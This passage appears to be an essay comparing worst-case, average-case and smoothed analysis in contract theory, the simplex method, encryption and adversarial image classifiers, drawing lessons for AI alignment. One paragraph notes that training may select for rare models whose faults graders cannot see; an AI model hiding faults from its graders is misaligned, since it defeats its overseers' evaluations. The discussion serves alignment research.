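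| Assumption | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| She knows one action, and any others may exist | 0.50 | 25 |
| She also knows that an expected output of *x* costs at least *x*²/400 | 0.50 | 50 |
| She knows the cost and expected output of every action, but not how much output varies | 0.25 | 75 |
| She knows one action and may draw the share at random | Between 0 and 0.62 | 38 |

In the second row, the agent can no longer produce output for free. If she pays half, an action with expected output *x* earns the agent at most *x*/2 − *x*²/400. This is highest when *x* is 100, so no action earns the agent more than the known one, and her guarantee doubles. Carroll proves that a linear contract is still optimal when the minimum cost depends only on expected output. If more variable output could be cheaper to produce, the best contract may include a term in the square of output.

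The third row uses an uncertainty set from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018). A linear contract is again optimal, because its expected cost to the principal does not depend on how output varies. But the principal no longer fears unknown actions, so she pays just enough to make the agent work. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents this result and Carroll's as two versions of the case for linear contracts. Zuo's *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends the case to agents who divide their effort among several tasks. The advice to pay a share of output therefore holds under quite different assumptions, but the best share depends on which assumptions are made. Carroll warns economists not to cite his theorem to justify assuming linear contracts in models where the principal knows everything, since the best share there is generally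 different.

Carroll's contract, which guarantees 25, is the best one only among contracts that involve no randomness. In *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, Peng and Tang (2024) let the principal draw the agent's share at random. Their adversary chooses which actions the agent can take, knowing how she will draw the share but not the result. Their formula gives a guarantee of about 38 here, and in other examples the advantage over a fixed share is arbitrarily large. The advantage disappears if the adversary sees the draw before choosing. But an agent's abilities seldom depend on a draw that has not happened yet, so an adversary who chooses before the draw seems more realistic.

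Each contract also has its own worst case. A principal who knew that the agent had a free action worth 50 could pay the agent next to nothing and keep almost all of the 50. Carroll proves more generally that, whatever set of actions the agent has, a principal who knew that set in advance could earn more than her guarantee.

Carroll's result does not depend on his uncertainty set being so large. The principal gets the same guarantee if she considers only two possibilities: the agent has just the known action, or it has one additional action of any kind. However, she cannot limit the additional action to ones that resemble the known action.

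Carroll's survey suggests that theorists can arrive at such sets by starting with a mechanism that seems reasonable, finding an intuitive argument for why it performs well in many environments, and then writing down a worst-case problem to which it is the natural solution. He adds that it would be welcome if another mechanism did better. This is a sensible way to discover theorems, but it weakens the evidence that a simple contract is robust, because the theorist may have chosen the uncertainty set to suit the contract, much as Pissarides chose his assumptions about job search. The guarantee is still valid for anyone whose situation falls within the set.

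### For and against the worst case

Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design: A Case for (and Against) the Worst Case*, argue that designers tend to learn the most from the hardest environments. They recount that Roger Myerson, while developing the theory of revenue-maximising auctions in the late 1970s, ran three small examples on a university computer. In two of them the buyers' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if she had known the values. In the third the values were independent, and the buyers' private information reduced her revenue. Myerson built his theory on independent values. Real values are very unlikely to be exactly independent, but the auctions he derived also work well in many other settings, whereas the optimal auctions for correlated values depend on side bets that suit only one set of beliefs.

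Brooks and Du see the worst-case rule as a systematic way to look for environments like Myerson's third example. They take the worst case over what participants might know and how they might play. A design with a high guarantee is portable, meaning it performs at least that well in every environment in the set. They also find that the hardest environments are fairly orderly, in that a participant's information amounts to how strongly she objects to what the designer wants. In many problems, the best guarantee equals the most the designer could achieve if she knew she was in the hardest environment. Unlike Carroll's principal, the designer then has a specific environment in which no design could beat her guarantee, and she can check whether that environment is believable.

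The worst case is sometimes realistic. When an object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows its value, the worst case is that bidders get independent clues and the value rises with the average of those clues, which Brooks and Du call "not an especially exotic functional form". If the seller has to sell the object, however, the worst case is that the bidders could work out its exact value by pooling what they know, which may be too much knowledge to assume. In problems such as taxation, where people cannot opt out, the worst case is that they know nothing, and the designer can then do no better than ignore them. Brooks and Du suggest excluding such cases by setting upper or lower limits on what participants know, though the theory for lower limits is still at an early stage.

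The first objection to the worst-case rule is that a single far-fetched environment can decide the choice, as the rare kind of model did with methods A and B. In Brooks and Du's version, the rule selects a mechanism that always yields 1 over another that yields 2 in every environment but one, where it yields 0.

Brooks and Du also give an example where the guarantee depends heavily on a modelling choice. Two people can pay for a public good that costs 1 and will almost certainly be worth 0.8 to each of them. If they split the cost, they gain 0.6 between them, and for any given state of their knowledge, some mechanism achieves nearly this. But Brooks and Du's theory requires each person to have an action that can't leave her worse off, whatever the other does. Here, that means paying nothing. If one person does this, the other would have to pay the full cost for something worth only 0.8 to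 her, so she refuses too. Every mechanism that meets the requirement therefore has an outcome where nobody pays, and the best guarantee is zero. A weaker requirement, that people expect not to lose by taking part, is at least as natural, so the zero guarantee looks like a modelling artefact.

Brooks and Du admit that they cannot define simplicity and that their approach may be a workaround for this. They recommend using the guarantee as a heuristic for finding new designs, then judging those designs on other grounds. Roughgarden similarly said that a standard can help people invent algorithms even if it predicts their performance poorly. Carroll defends the approach by arguing that few real decision-makers maximise a worst case, but few have probabilities for every possibility either, and both extremes can provide useful insights.

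### Other rules for the same problem

The worst-case rule also leaves many ties between designs. Suppose that a buyer orders from a supplier whose cost per unit is 2, 4 or 6, and only the supplier knows which. To the buyer, *q* units are worth 10*q* − *q*²/2. If the cost is 6, her best order is 4 units for 24, which leaves her with 32 − 24 = 8. No design can guarantee her more than 8, and she can guarantee that much by offering this contract alone, since any supplier would accept it. But she could also give the supplier a choice between this contract and a second one, 8 units for 36. Only a supplier with a cost of 2 would choose the second, and the buyer would then get 48 − 36 = 12 instead of 8. The worst-case rule ranks the two designs equally because they differ only when the cost is 2.

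In the lecture slides *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan applies several rules to a problem of this kind and shows that infinitely many designs can tie in this way. Many are dominated, meaning another design does at least as well in every case and better in some. The table gives the buyer's result under different rules. Its averages assume the three costs are equally likely. Regret is the gap between her result and what she could have got if she had known the cost.

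| Rule | Cost is 2 | Cost is 4 | Cost is 6 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 24 | 16 | 0 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Worst case, with a single contract | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Lexicographic worst case | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Smallest largest regret | 25.7 | 11.7 | 1.7 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Highest average with a floor of 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10.7 | 16 |
| Highest average with a floor of 6 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 12.7 | 12 |

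Discarding dominated designs is the least controversial improvement, but on its own it eliminates the single contract and leaves every other design in the table.

A lexicographic rule compares designs by their worst result, then breaks ties by the next worst, and so on. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, shows that in finite problems this is equivalent to treating each worse case as infinitely more likely than any better one. This extreme belief affects the choice. Compared with the design that has the highest average and a floor of 8, the lexicographic design gives up 4 when the cost is 2 to gain 2 when the cost is 4. It would still do so if a cost of 2 were a thousand times as likely. Kambhampati finds that the rule selects efficient designs in standard sales and auction problems. But when a profit-seeking firm uses the rule to supply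 a public good to a large population, there is an appreciable chance that it produces the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

Minimising the largest regret gives a much better average here, but a poor result when the cost is 6. The buyer could gain at most 8 from such a supplier even if she knew the cost, so the rule gives that case little weight. Pavan describes work by Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya on a regulator who knows neither a monopolist's costs nor the demand for its product. A regulator who cares only about consumers can minimise the largest regret by capping the price at half the most that anyone might pay. Regulators already use price caps, which counts somewhat in the rule's favour. But regret has to be measured against a benchmark, and Carroll notes that the theorist has some freedom in choosing it.

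In *Robust Procurement Design*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) study a buyer who has a model estimated from past data but does not fully trust it. She first finds the designs with the best guaranteed payoff, then picks the one with the highest average payoff under the model. If she is unsure only about costs, the solution is usually to follow the model but never order less than the efficient quantity for the most expensive supplier. In the example, the model alone would have her order nothing from a supplier whose cost is 6, because offering terms that this supplier would accept means paying the cheaper ones more. The minimum makes her order 4 units instead. Her average payoff under the model falls from 13.3 to 10.7, but she still gets 8 if expensive suppliers turn out to be far more common than the data suggested.

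Mishra and colleagues also allow her to accept a fraction of the best guarantee. With a floor of 6 instead of 8, her average recovers to 12.7. She still has to decide which suppliers to include when she calculates the floor. If she included suppliers with unit costs above 10, at which no order is worth placing, the best guarantee would be zero and she could simply follow her model.

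## The simplex method: a worst case that rarely occurs in practice

When computer scientists analyze an algorithm, they usually choose an uncertainty set that contains every possible input of a given size, so their guarantees are often as unhelpful as the buyer's zero. Roughgarden thinks the simplex method is probably the most famous example of this approach failing. It is a useful comparison for alignment because people have used the method for nearly eighty years and know how rarely its worst case occurs.

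### From corner to corner

The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a quantity, such as profit, within limits, where the quantity and the limits are all expressed as weighted sums. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a furniture company that earns three times as much on an armoire, and twice as much on a bed, as on a chair. It can make at most 50 items a month, including at most 20 armoires and 24 chairs. The plans within these limits form a solid with flat faces and eight corners, and at least one corner is always a most profitable plan.

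George Dantzig, who worked for the US Air Force, invented the method in 1947. It starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a better corner, and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. Starting from no furniture, the company might first make 20 armoires, for a profit of 60, and then add 30 beds, for a profit of 120, the best possible. If it added chairs first, it would need four steps. When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule decides which one to take.

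Large programs have far too many corners to check one by one, but the simplex method visits very few of them. Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the numbers of variables and constraints. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that nobody has seen the method run slowly.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs that make it extremely slow. One version has *d* variables and asks for the largest possible *x*<sub>d</sub>, subject to

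$$0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad \tfrac14x_{j-1}\le x_j\le 1-\tfrac14x_{j-1}\quad\text{for } j=2,\dots,d.$$

These limits describe a slightly squashed cube with 2<sup>d</sup> corners. Suppose the pivot rule always changes the lowest-numbered variable that brings an improvement. With two variables, the method starts at (0, 0) and goes through (1, ¼) and (1, ¾) to (0, 1), so it visits all four corners. With three, it visits the four corners of the bottom face, crosses to the top face, and visits its four corners in reverse order. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, and the method still visits them all, taking 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 steps.

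In this worst case, the simplex method takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps with 50 variables, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Practical experience suggests that a program of that size should take a few hundred steps at most. The last corner is next to the first, so a different rule for choosing the next corner could have finished in one step.

Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every major pivot rule. As in the builder–breaker game, each construction works only against particular rules. Nobody knows whether any rule always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. Such a rule can exist only if there is always a reasonably short path to the best corner. *The maximum diameter of d-dimensional simplicial complexes* (2026) notes that if the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, no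 pivot rule can be polynomial in the worst case. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, according to *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026).

Worst-case analysis is also a poor basis for choosing a method. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always solves linear programs in polynomial time. Its worst case is better than the simplex method's, but in practice it is much slower.

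### Adding a little noise

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average for random linear programs. Real programs have structure that random ones lack, so these proofs did not fully explain why the method is fast in practice. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) quotes the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning that it is a mistake to "psychologically link a random matrix with the intuitive notion of a 'typical' matrix".

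Spielman and Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks any input *x*, and then nature adds a small amount of random noise to its numbers. The analyst works out the expected running time over the noise and takes the worst case over the adversary's choices:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_g\big[T(x+\sigma g)\big]$$

Here *T* is the running time, *g* is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and *σ* sets the size of the noise relative to the input. This is ordinary worst-case analysis when there is no noise, and it becomes average-case analysis when there is so much noise that the adversary's choice of input no longer matters.

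Suppose a typical program takes 100 steps and a bad one takes 10<sup>15</sup>. To keep the expected number of steps below 200, the noise must produce a bad program less than once in 10<sup>13</sup> attempts. This must hold near every program the adversary could pick, including Klee and Minty's. A low average over all programs is much less reassuring, because the bad ones could be concentrated in the small region where real problems lie.

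Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial expected running time in this setting. Their bound was very large, and later researchers reduced it. The table omits constant factors and less important terms. In it, *n* is the number of constraints.

| Result | Bound on expected steps | Increase in the bound if the noise is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | *σ*<sup>−30</sup> *d*<sup>55</sup> *n*<sup>86</sup> | 10<sup>60</sup> times |
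| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | *σ*<sup>−3/2</sup> *d*<sup>13/4</sup> (log *n*)<sup>7/4</sup> | 1,000 times |
| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | *σ*<sup>−1/2</sup> *d*<sup>11/4</sup> (log *n*)<sup>7/4</sup> | 10 times |

With 50 variables, 100 constraints and *σ* = 0.01, the 2001 bound is about 10<sup>325</sup> steps, far more than the 10<sup>15</sup> steps of the Klee–Minty program. The 2001 bound shows how the running time grows, but it is too large to be a useful estimate. The 2025 bound is in the millions, still far above the number of steps people observe in practice.

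Bach and Huiberts also proved that no pivot rule can improve on the power of *σ* in their bound. The programs in that proof have about (4/*σ*)<sup>d</sup> constraints. With *σ* = 0.01 and ten variables, that is 10<sup>26</sup> constraints, more than anyone could write down, so this proof also relies on an unrealistic worst case.

### Which noise is realistic?

Researchers commonly take smoothed analysis to show that hard linear programs are brittle, because they depend on details that a slight disturbance destroys. Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, told Quanta Magazine that the 2025 result was "the first really convincing explanation for the method's practical efficiency". That same month, Bach, Huiberts and two co-authors published a much less favourable assessment of smoothed analysis.

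Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that in most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in the constraint table are non-zero. The Klee–Minty program is also mostly zeros. Smoothed analysis adds noise to every entry, so every constraint then involves every variable. If moderate noise changes only the non-zero entries, the exponential Klee–Minty path survives under the lowest-number rule, because the construction works with any fractions between 0 and ½ in place of the quarters, even unequal ones.

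For that rule, the claim that hard cases vanish under slight noise looks like an artefact of adding noise to every entry. Spielman and Teng had themselves named the loss of zero entries as a weakness of their model.

Bach and colleagues also question whether independent noise is a good model of measurement error. In one standard test problem, changing the untidy coefficients of a single constraint by as little as 0.1 per cent each makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150 per cent on average. The coefficients are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys.

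Their alternative, by-the-book analysis, is a form of calibration. They read the manuals and source code of leading solvers, talked to developers, and measured the feasible regions of benchmark problems. They found that major solvers themselves add random noise to the constraint limits and accept solutions that exceed a limit by about one millionth. They then proved that a simplex method takes polynomial expected time, given noise of this kind and assumptions about scale that they could check against the benchmarks. Their proof keeps the zeros unchanged. They acknowledge that it still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen for mathematical convenience.

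They also insist on choosing the assumptions before proving the bound, which is nearly the opposite of Carroll's advice to start with a mechanism that works. Choosing the assumptions first makes it harder to select them just because they produce the desired theorem, but it requires a population that researchers can examine. With the simplex method, everyone already agreed that bad cases were rare, and the theorists were only trying to explain why.

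### Paging, clustering and neural networks

A computer keeps recently used blocks of data, called pages, in a small fast memory. When this memory is full and the computer needs another page, it has to discard one. Textbooks recommend discarding the least recently used page (LRU), which usually works better than discarding the page that arrived first (FIFO). Suppose the memory holds three pages and a program asks for A, B, C, A, D and A. When D arrives, LRU discards B, while FIFO discards A and has to fetch it again immediately.

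Worst-case analysis cannot distinguish between the two policies. If the program cycles through A, B, C and D, both discard each page just before the program requests it again, so every request fails. For any policy that doesn't use randomness, there is some sequence in which every request fails. A policy with advance knowledge of the requests would fail on at most one in three.

*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) describes how Susanne Albers and colleagues solved this problem by shrinking the uncertainty set. They limited how many different pages a program may request in any stretch of a given length, because real programs tend to return to the same pages. Under every such limit they considered, LRU has the best possible worst case, and under some, FIFO does strictly worse. If the number of different pages grows only as the square root of the length of the stretch, LRU with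 room for 10,000 pages fails on at most about 1 per cent of requests. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only sequences that resemble real ones.

A suitable set is harder to find for clustering, the task of sorting data points into natural groups. Finding the best grouping is computationally intractable in the worst case under most standard definitions, but simple algorithms routinely find sensible groups. In *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012) argue that people care only about data that can be clustered well, and that good clusterings are often easy to find when they exist. A hard instance might be a cloud of points with no meaningful groups.

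Ben-David (2015), in *Clustering is Easy When ... What?*, replied that the proofs available at the time required implausibly tidy data. One guarantee required the centres of clusters to be at least 200 times as far apart as the average distance from a point to the centre of its own cluster. Users also had no efficient way to check whether their data met the conditions, because the conditions refer to the best clustering, which is what users were trying to find. Ben-David still believed that many practical problems are fairly easy, but thought theorists had not yet found the right description of them. Theorists later proved that several of these problems are easy whenever the best grouping stays the same after any of the distances are stretched by up to a factor of two. This condition is milder, but it is still a guess that real data meet it.

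Neural networks are a third example. Training one usually means minimising a function with many peaks and valleys. Researchers used to dismiss such problems as intractable because of their worst case, which would have discouraged anyone from training a large network. But gradient descent often finds a good solution quickly, for reasons Roughgarden describes as a mystery.

### What worst-case analysis does well

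Worst-case analysis needs no model of the data, which matters for general-purpose tools such as a programming language's sorting routine, whose developers cannot know what people will sort. Roughgarden judges that worst-case analysis predicts performance poorly unless an algorithm runs about equally fast on all inputs of the same size, and that it gives mixed results when used to rank algorithms. But he credits it with thousands of new algorithms, many of them practical. For linear programs, interior-point methods are guaranteed to run in polynomial time and compete with the simplex method in practice.

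An average-case model can be a worse guide than the worst case when its random inputs don't resemble real ones. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, gives the example of QuickSort, which picks an item, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. A version that always picks the first item takes about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if they are already sorted, because one part is always empty. Sorted lists are a negligible fraction of possible orderings, but people often sort lists that are already in order.

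An algorithm can also rely too heavily on a particular kind of randomness. Suppose that any two people in a network are friends with probability one half, except that the members of a hidden group are all friends with each other. If the group is large enough, its members have the most friends, so an algorithm can find them by picking the people with the most friends. But if an adversary deletes enough friendships between members and outsiders, the members no longer stand out and the algorithm fails, even though the group is intact. Roughgarden uses this example to argue for models that combine chance with an adversary, since they encourage more robust algorithms.

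In the hidden-group example, the adversary acts after chance, whereas in smoothed analysis the adversary acts first, so the noise added afterwards can destroy whatever it has built. The order hardly matters for ordinary linear programs, because people write them to schedule flights or mix animal feed, not to defeat the solver. Training a neural network is more like the hidden-group example, because the starting parameters are random and training then selects for a high score. That selection may favour rare models whose faults the graders cannot see, even without a deliberate attacker. The simplex method's good record is therefore a reason to discount rare failures only where nothing selects for them.

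## Encryption and image classifiers: two definitions of an attacker

In computer security, attackers look for rare failures. If a cipher leaks one message in a billion, an attacker who knows this will try to make people send that message. Cryptographers therefore define what an attacker may do and look for methods that withstand everything the definition allows. Researchers who defend image classifiers do the same. The cryptographers' definition has served them well for more than forty years, but many results obtained with the usual definition for image classifiers depend on its details.

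### The indistinguishability game

The standard test of an encryption scheme is a game between an attacker and a referee. The referee generates a key, and the attacker picks any two messages of the same length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better the attacker does:

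$$\text{advantage} = 2\,\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

An attacker who is right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.02. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer.

The attacker may also encrypt messages during the game, as anyone can in public-key encryption, because the encryption key is public. This is enough to defeat any cipher that always encrypts a given message the same way. Suppose the two messages are "yes" and "no". The attacker encrypts both, sees which result matches the referee's, and wins every time without learning anything about the secret key. Longer keys would not help. A secure scheme therefore has to mix fresh random numbers into each encryption, so that the same message produces a different result every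 time.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this kind of definition in 1982. They proved that a scheme that passes the test also has semantic security, which means that seeing an encrypted message does not help an efficient attacker work out anything about its contents. The game is artificial, since attackers rarely get to choose the two messages someone might send. But as with the lorries on the bridge, an attacker who can't tell apart two messages of their own choosing can't tell apart messages that someone else chose either.

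### Why "any efficient attacker" is a good uncertainty set

The definition has to limit the attacker's computing power, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years. Cryptographers usually call an attacker efficient if its running time is polynomial in the key length.

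The definition used in encryption limits how much computation attackers can use but not how they use it, so a proof covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Real attackers face the same limit. They also search deliberately for weaknesses and share what they find, so they are opponents in Shlegeris's sense rather than random bad luck.

Early cryptographers worked with informal stories, as Christiano does. In *My research methodology*, he says these stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security. He adds that cryptographers still return to informal stories when they need a new definition, and that they worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true.

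This precedent gives some support to Christiano's method, but it shows only that informal stories can lead to a good definition. He points out that a theorist who worries about a certain kind of graph can write down every point and line in it, but nobody can make a story about the world fully precise. The encryption game avoids this difficulty by including only messages, a key and a coin toss. Its referee always knows the right answer, whereas the humans in ELK often cannot tell whether the reporter's answer is right.

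Leaving the world out of the definition also limits what a proof covers. The attacker in the game sees only encrypted messages, but a real one might measure how long a computer takes to decrypt them, or send altered messages and watch for errors. Cryptographers dealt with altered messages by defining a harder game, in which the attacker can have other encrypted messages decrypted. Timing needs separate precautions. The proof doesn't cover message length either. The game requires the two messages to have the same length because encryption normally reveals roughly how long a message is.

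### From the hardest lattice to a random key

A security proof is usually a reduction. The cryptographer shows how to turn any attacker who wins the game into an algorithm for some mathematical problem, so that if the problem is hard, no such attacker exists. Nobody has proved that any suitable problem is hard. Doing so would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

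The problem must also be hard for nearly every key the referee might generate, not just in the worst case. Factoring large numbers seems to be hard in the worst case, but half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can find a factor of those. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a cipher on a packing problem whose worst cases are believed to be intractable. Adi Shamir broke the basic version a few years later, because its keys produced only a special kind of instance that turned out to be easy. A cipher is worthless if its hard cases are rare, even though the same rarity is an advantage for the simplex method.

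For some problems, we can prove that random cases are as hard as any. Suppose we want the power *x* for which 2<sup>*x*</sup> leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. We pick a random number, say 7, and multiply 9 by 2<sup>7</sup>, which changes the remainder to 8. The new problem looks random, and its answer is 3, since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. The remainders repeat every ten powers, so *x* + 7 could be 3 or 13. Since *x* can't be negative, we take 13, and *x* is 6. With large numbers, a solver that handled only one random problem in a hundred could therefore solve any problem with the same divisor. We would multiply by a new random power each time and check the answer, succeeding after about a hundred attempts on average.

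In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a more far-reaching link of this kind for lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, generated by adding and subtracting a set of basic vectors. It is hard to find a vector between grid points that is nearly as short as the shortest one. In outline, Ajtai's argument starts with an arbitrary lattice and some long vectors in it. It uses these vectors to pick random points, then adds just enough noise to make the points look like a randomly generated problem. A solver for random problems then finds a small combination of the points that cancels out, which yields a lattice vector shorter than the original ones. Repeating the process gives shorter and shorter vectors, up to a limit.

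Anyone who could solve the random problems efficiently could therefore find fairly short vectors in every lattice. So if this is hard for even some lattices, the random problems are hard too, and a cryptographer can generate keys at random without knowing which lattices are the hard ones. This is one of the few cases where a worst-case assumption gives a guarantee about the average case.

Oded Regev later proved a similar link for learning with errors (LWE), which is more convenient for encryption. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, define it compactly. The solver sees random vectors *a* together with the values

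$$\langle a,s\rangle + e \pmod q$$

and has to find the secret vector *s*, where ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and each *e* is a small random error. Take *q* = 17 and *s* = (3, 5). For *a* = (2, 7), the sum is 6 + 35 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, and an error of 1 makes it 8. Without errors, two such equations would usually reveal *s* by school algebra. With errors and hundreds of entries, nobody knows an efficient method.

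To encrypt a bit, the sender adds 8, about half of *q*, if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. In this example, a 1 becomes 8 + 8 = 16. The receiver, who knows *s*, subtracts 7 and gets 9, which is much closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit was 1. Since every encryption uses a new *a* and a new error, the attacker can't win by encrypting both messages and comparing.

Regev's link means that an efficient LWE solver would also solve short-vector problems on all lattices of a given dimension. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) announced a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE and used the link to conclude that such problems could be solved efficiently too. He withdrew the algorithm after other researchers found an error, but the error did not affect Regev's link.

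The theorems hold for certain sizes of error and modulus, and some practical schemes use settings outside those ranges. Designers choose key sizes mainly by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. The theorems and their proofs are therefore evidence that the general design is sound, but they don't directly give the strength of a particular key.

### What happened when an assumption weakened

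Most of the lattice encryption that people are now adopting also assumes that adding an algebraic pattern to the lattices doesn't make them much easier to attack. Designers use these structured lattices because general lattices require large keys. With blocks of size 256, the pattern lets a computer store 256 numbers instead of a table of 65,536. The worst-case guarantee then covers only lattices with the same pattern, and it is weaker if the pattern makes all of them easier to attack.

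Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices of this kind. They are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break older systems such as RSA. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model, including a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier and published an assessment the same day. Structured lattices of this type consist of *k* blocks of size *n*, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

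$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the number of blocks. For a fixed *k* this grows quasi-polynomially with *n*, much more slowly than the exponential growth that cryptographers had expected.

A hypothetical example shows how such an attack can matter in theory but be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps and the new one takes *n* to the power of 20 log<sub>2</sub> *n*, where 20 stands in for poly(*k*).

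| Block size *n* | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>1,280</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 2<sup>3,380</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>32,768</sup> | 2<sup>5,120</sup> |

The new attack is impractically slow at a block size of 256 and is better than the old one only for much larger blocks. But if someone could reduce the 20 to 1, the new attack would take only 2<sup>64</sup> steps at 256, and people could no longer rely on the old estimate of 2<sup>128</sup> for protection against a large quantum computer.

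ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so the slow growth in *n* doesn't apply to them directly. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The panel nevertheless expected improvements soon, and called it a key question whether they would make systems in use easier to break.

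The security proofs themselves are as valid as before. They still establish that anyone who breaks the encryption can solve a structured lattice problem. What changed was the reason for believing that problem to be hard. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), shortly before the papers appeared, that two structured versions of LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". (By the textbook standard, an attacker who needs quasi-polynomial time is still not efficient, since that grows faster than any fixed power. Cryptographers want a much larger margin than the textbook requires.)

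Because the assumptions are explicit, cryptographers could also tell which systems had lost support. General lattices lack the structure that the attack exploits. Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on general lattices, and CIRG took the results as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in structured lattices over the long term and more confident in unstructured ones.

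Aaronson asked in 2022 why the standards bodies did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The standards bodies had accepted an extra assumption to gain efficiency. Alignment theorists face a similar choice when they insist that a method be competitive, though they can't look up in a table how much efficiency they would lose by relaxing that requirement.

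The practical advice changed less than the theory. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency will also retire older algorithms earlier than planned, without giving new dates. CIRG explained that delay would be worse, because a quantum computer needs far fewer resources to break the older systems than to run the new attack.

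CIRG also recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and designing systems in which people can quickly replace a broken scheme. The premise of both recommendations is that some hardness assumptions will fail, and one recently had. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They exploit OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

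A discovery can do more immediate damage. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as another standard. CyberScoop reported that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice halves its effective key strength. If strength is counted in bits, an attack that should have taken 2<sup>128</sup> steps takes 2<sup>64</sup>. Doubling the key size would fix this but remove much of HAWK's appeal. No system in use depended on HAWK, which is a good argument for attacking schemes before people adopt them. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan said that the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more is having the people with the best AI models try to break it.

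### Eight steps out of 255

An image classifier is a network that assigns labels such as "cat" or "lorry" to pictures. In 2013 researchers found that they could make such networks mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to train the classifier to perform well even when someone changes the data in the worst possible way.

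Before anyone can do this, they have to say which variations count. The standard rule lets the attacker change every pixel value, but each by no more than a fixed amount. In a common benchmark built on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each of them by up to 8. Training then looks for the network parameters *θ* that minimise

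$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

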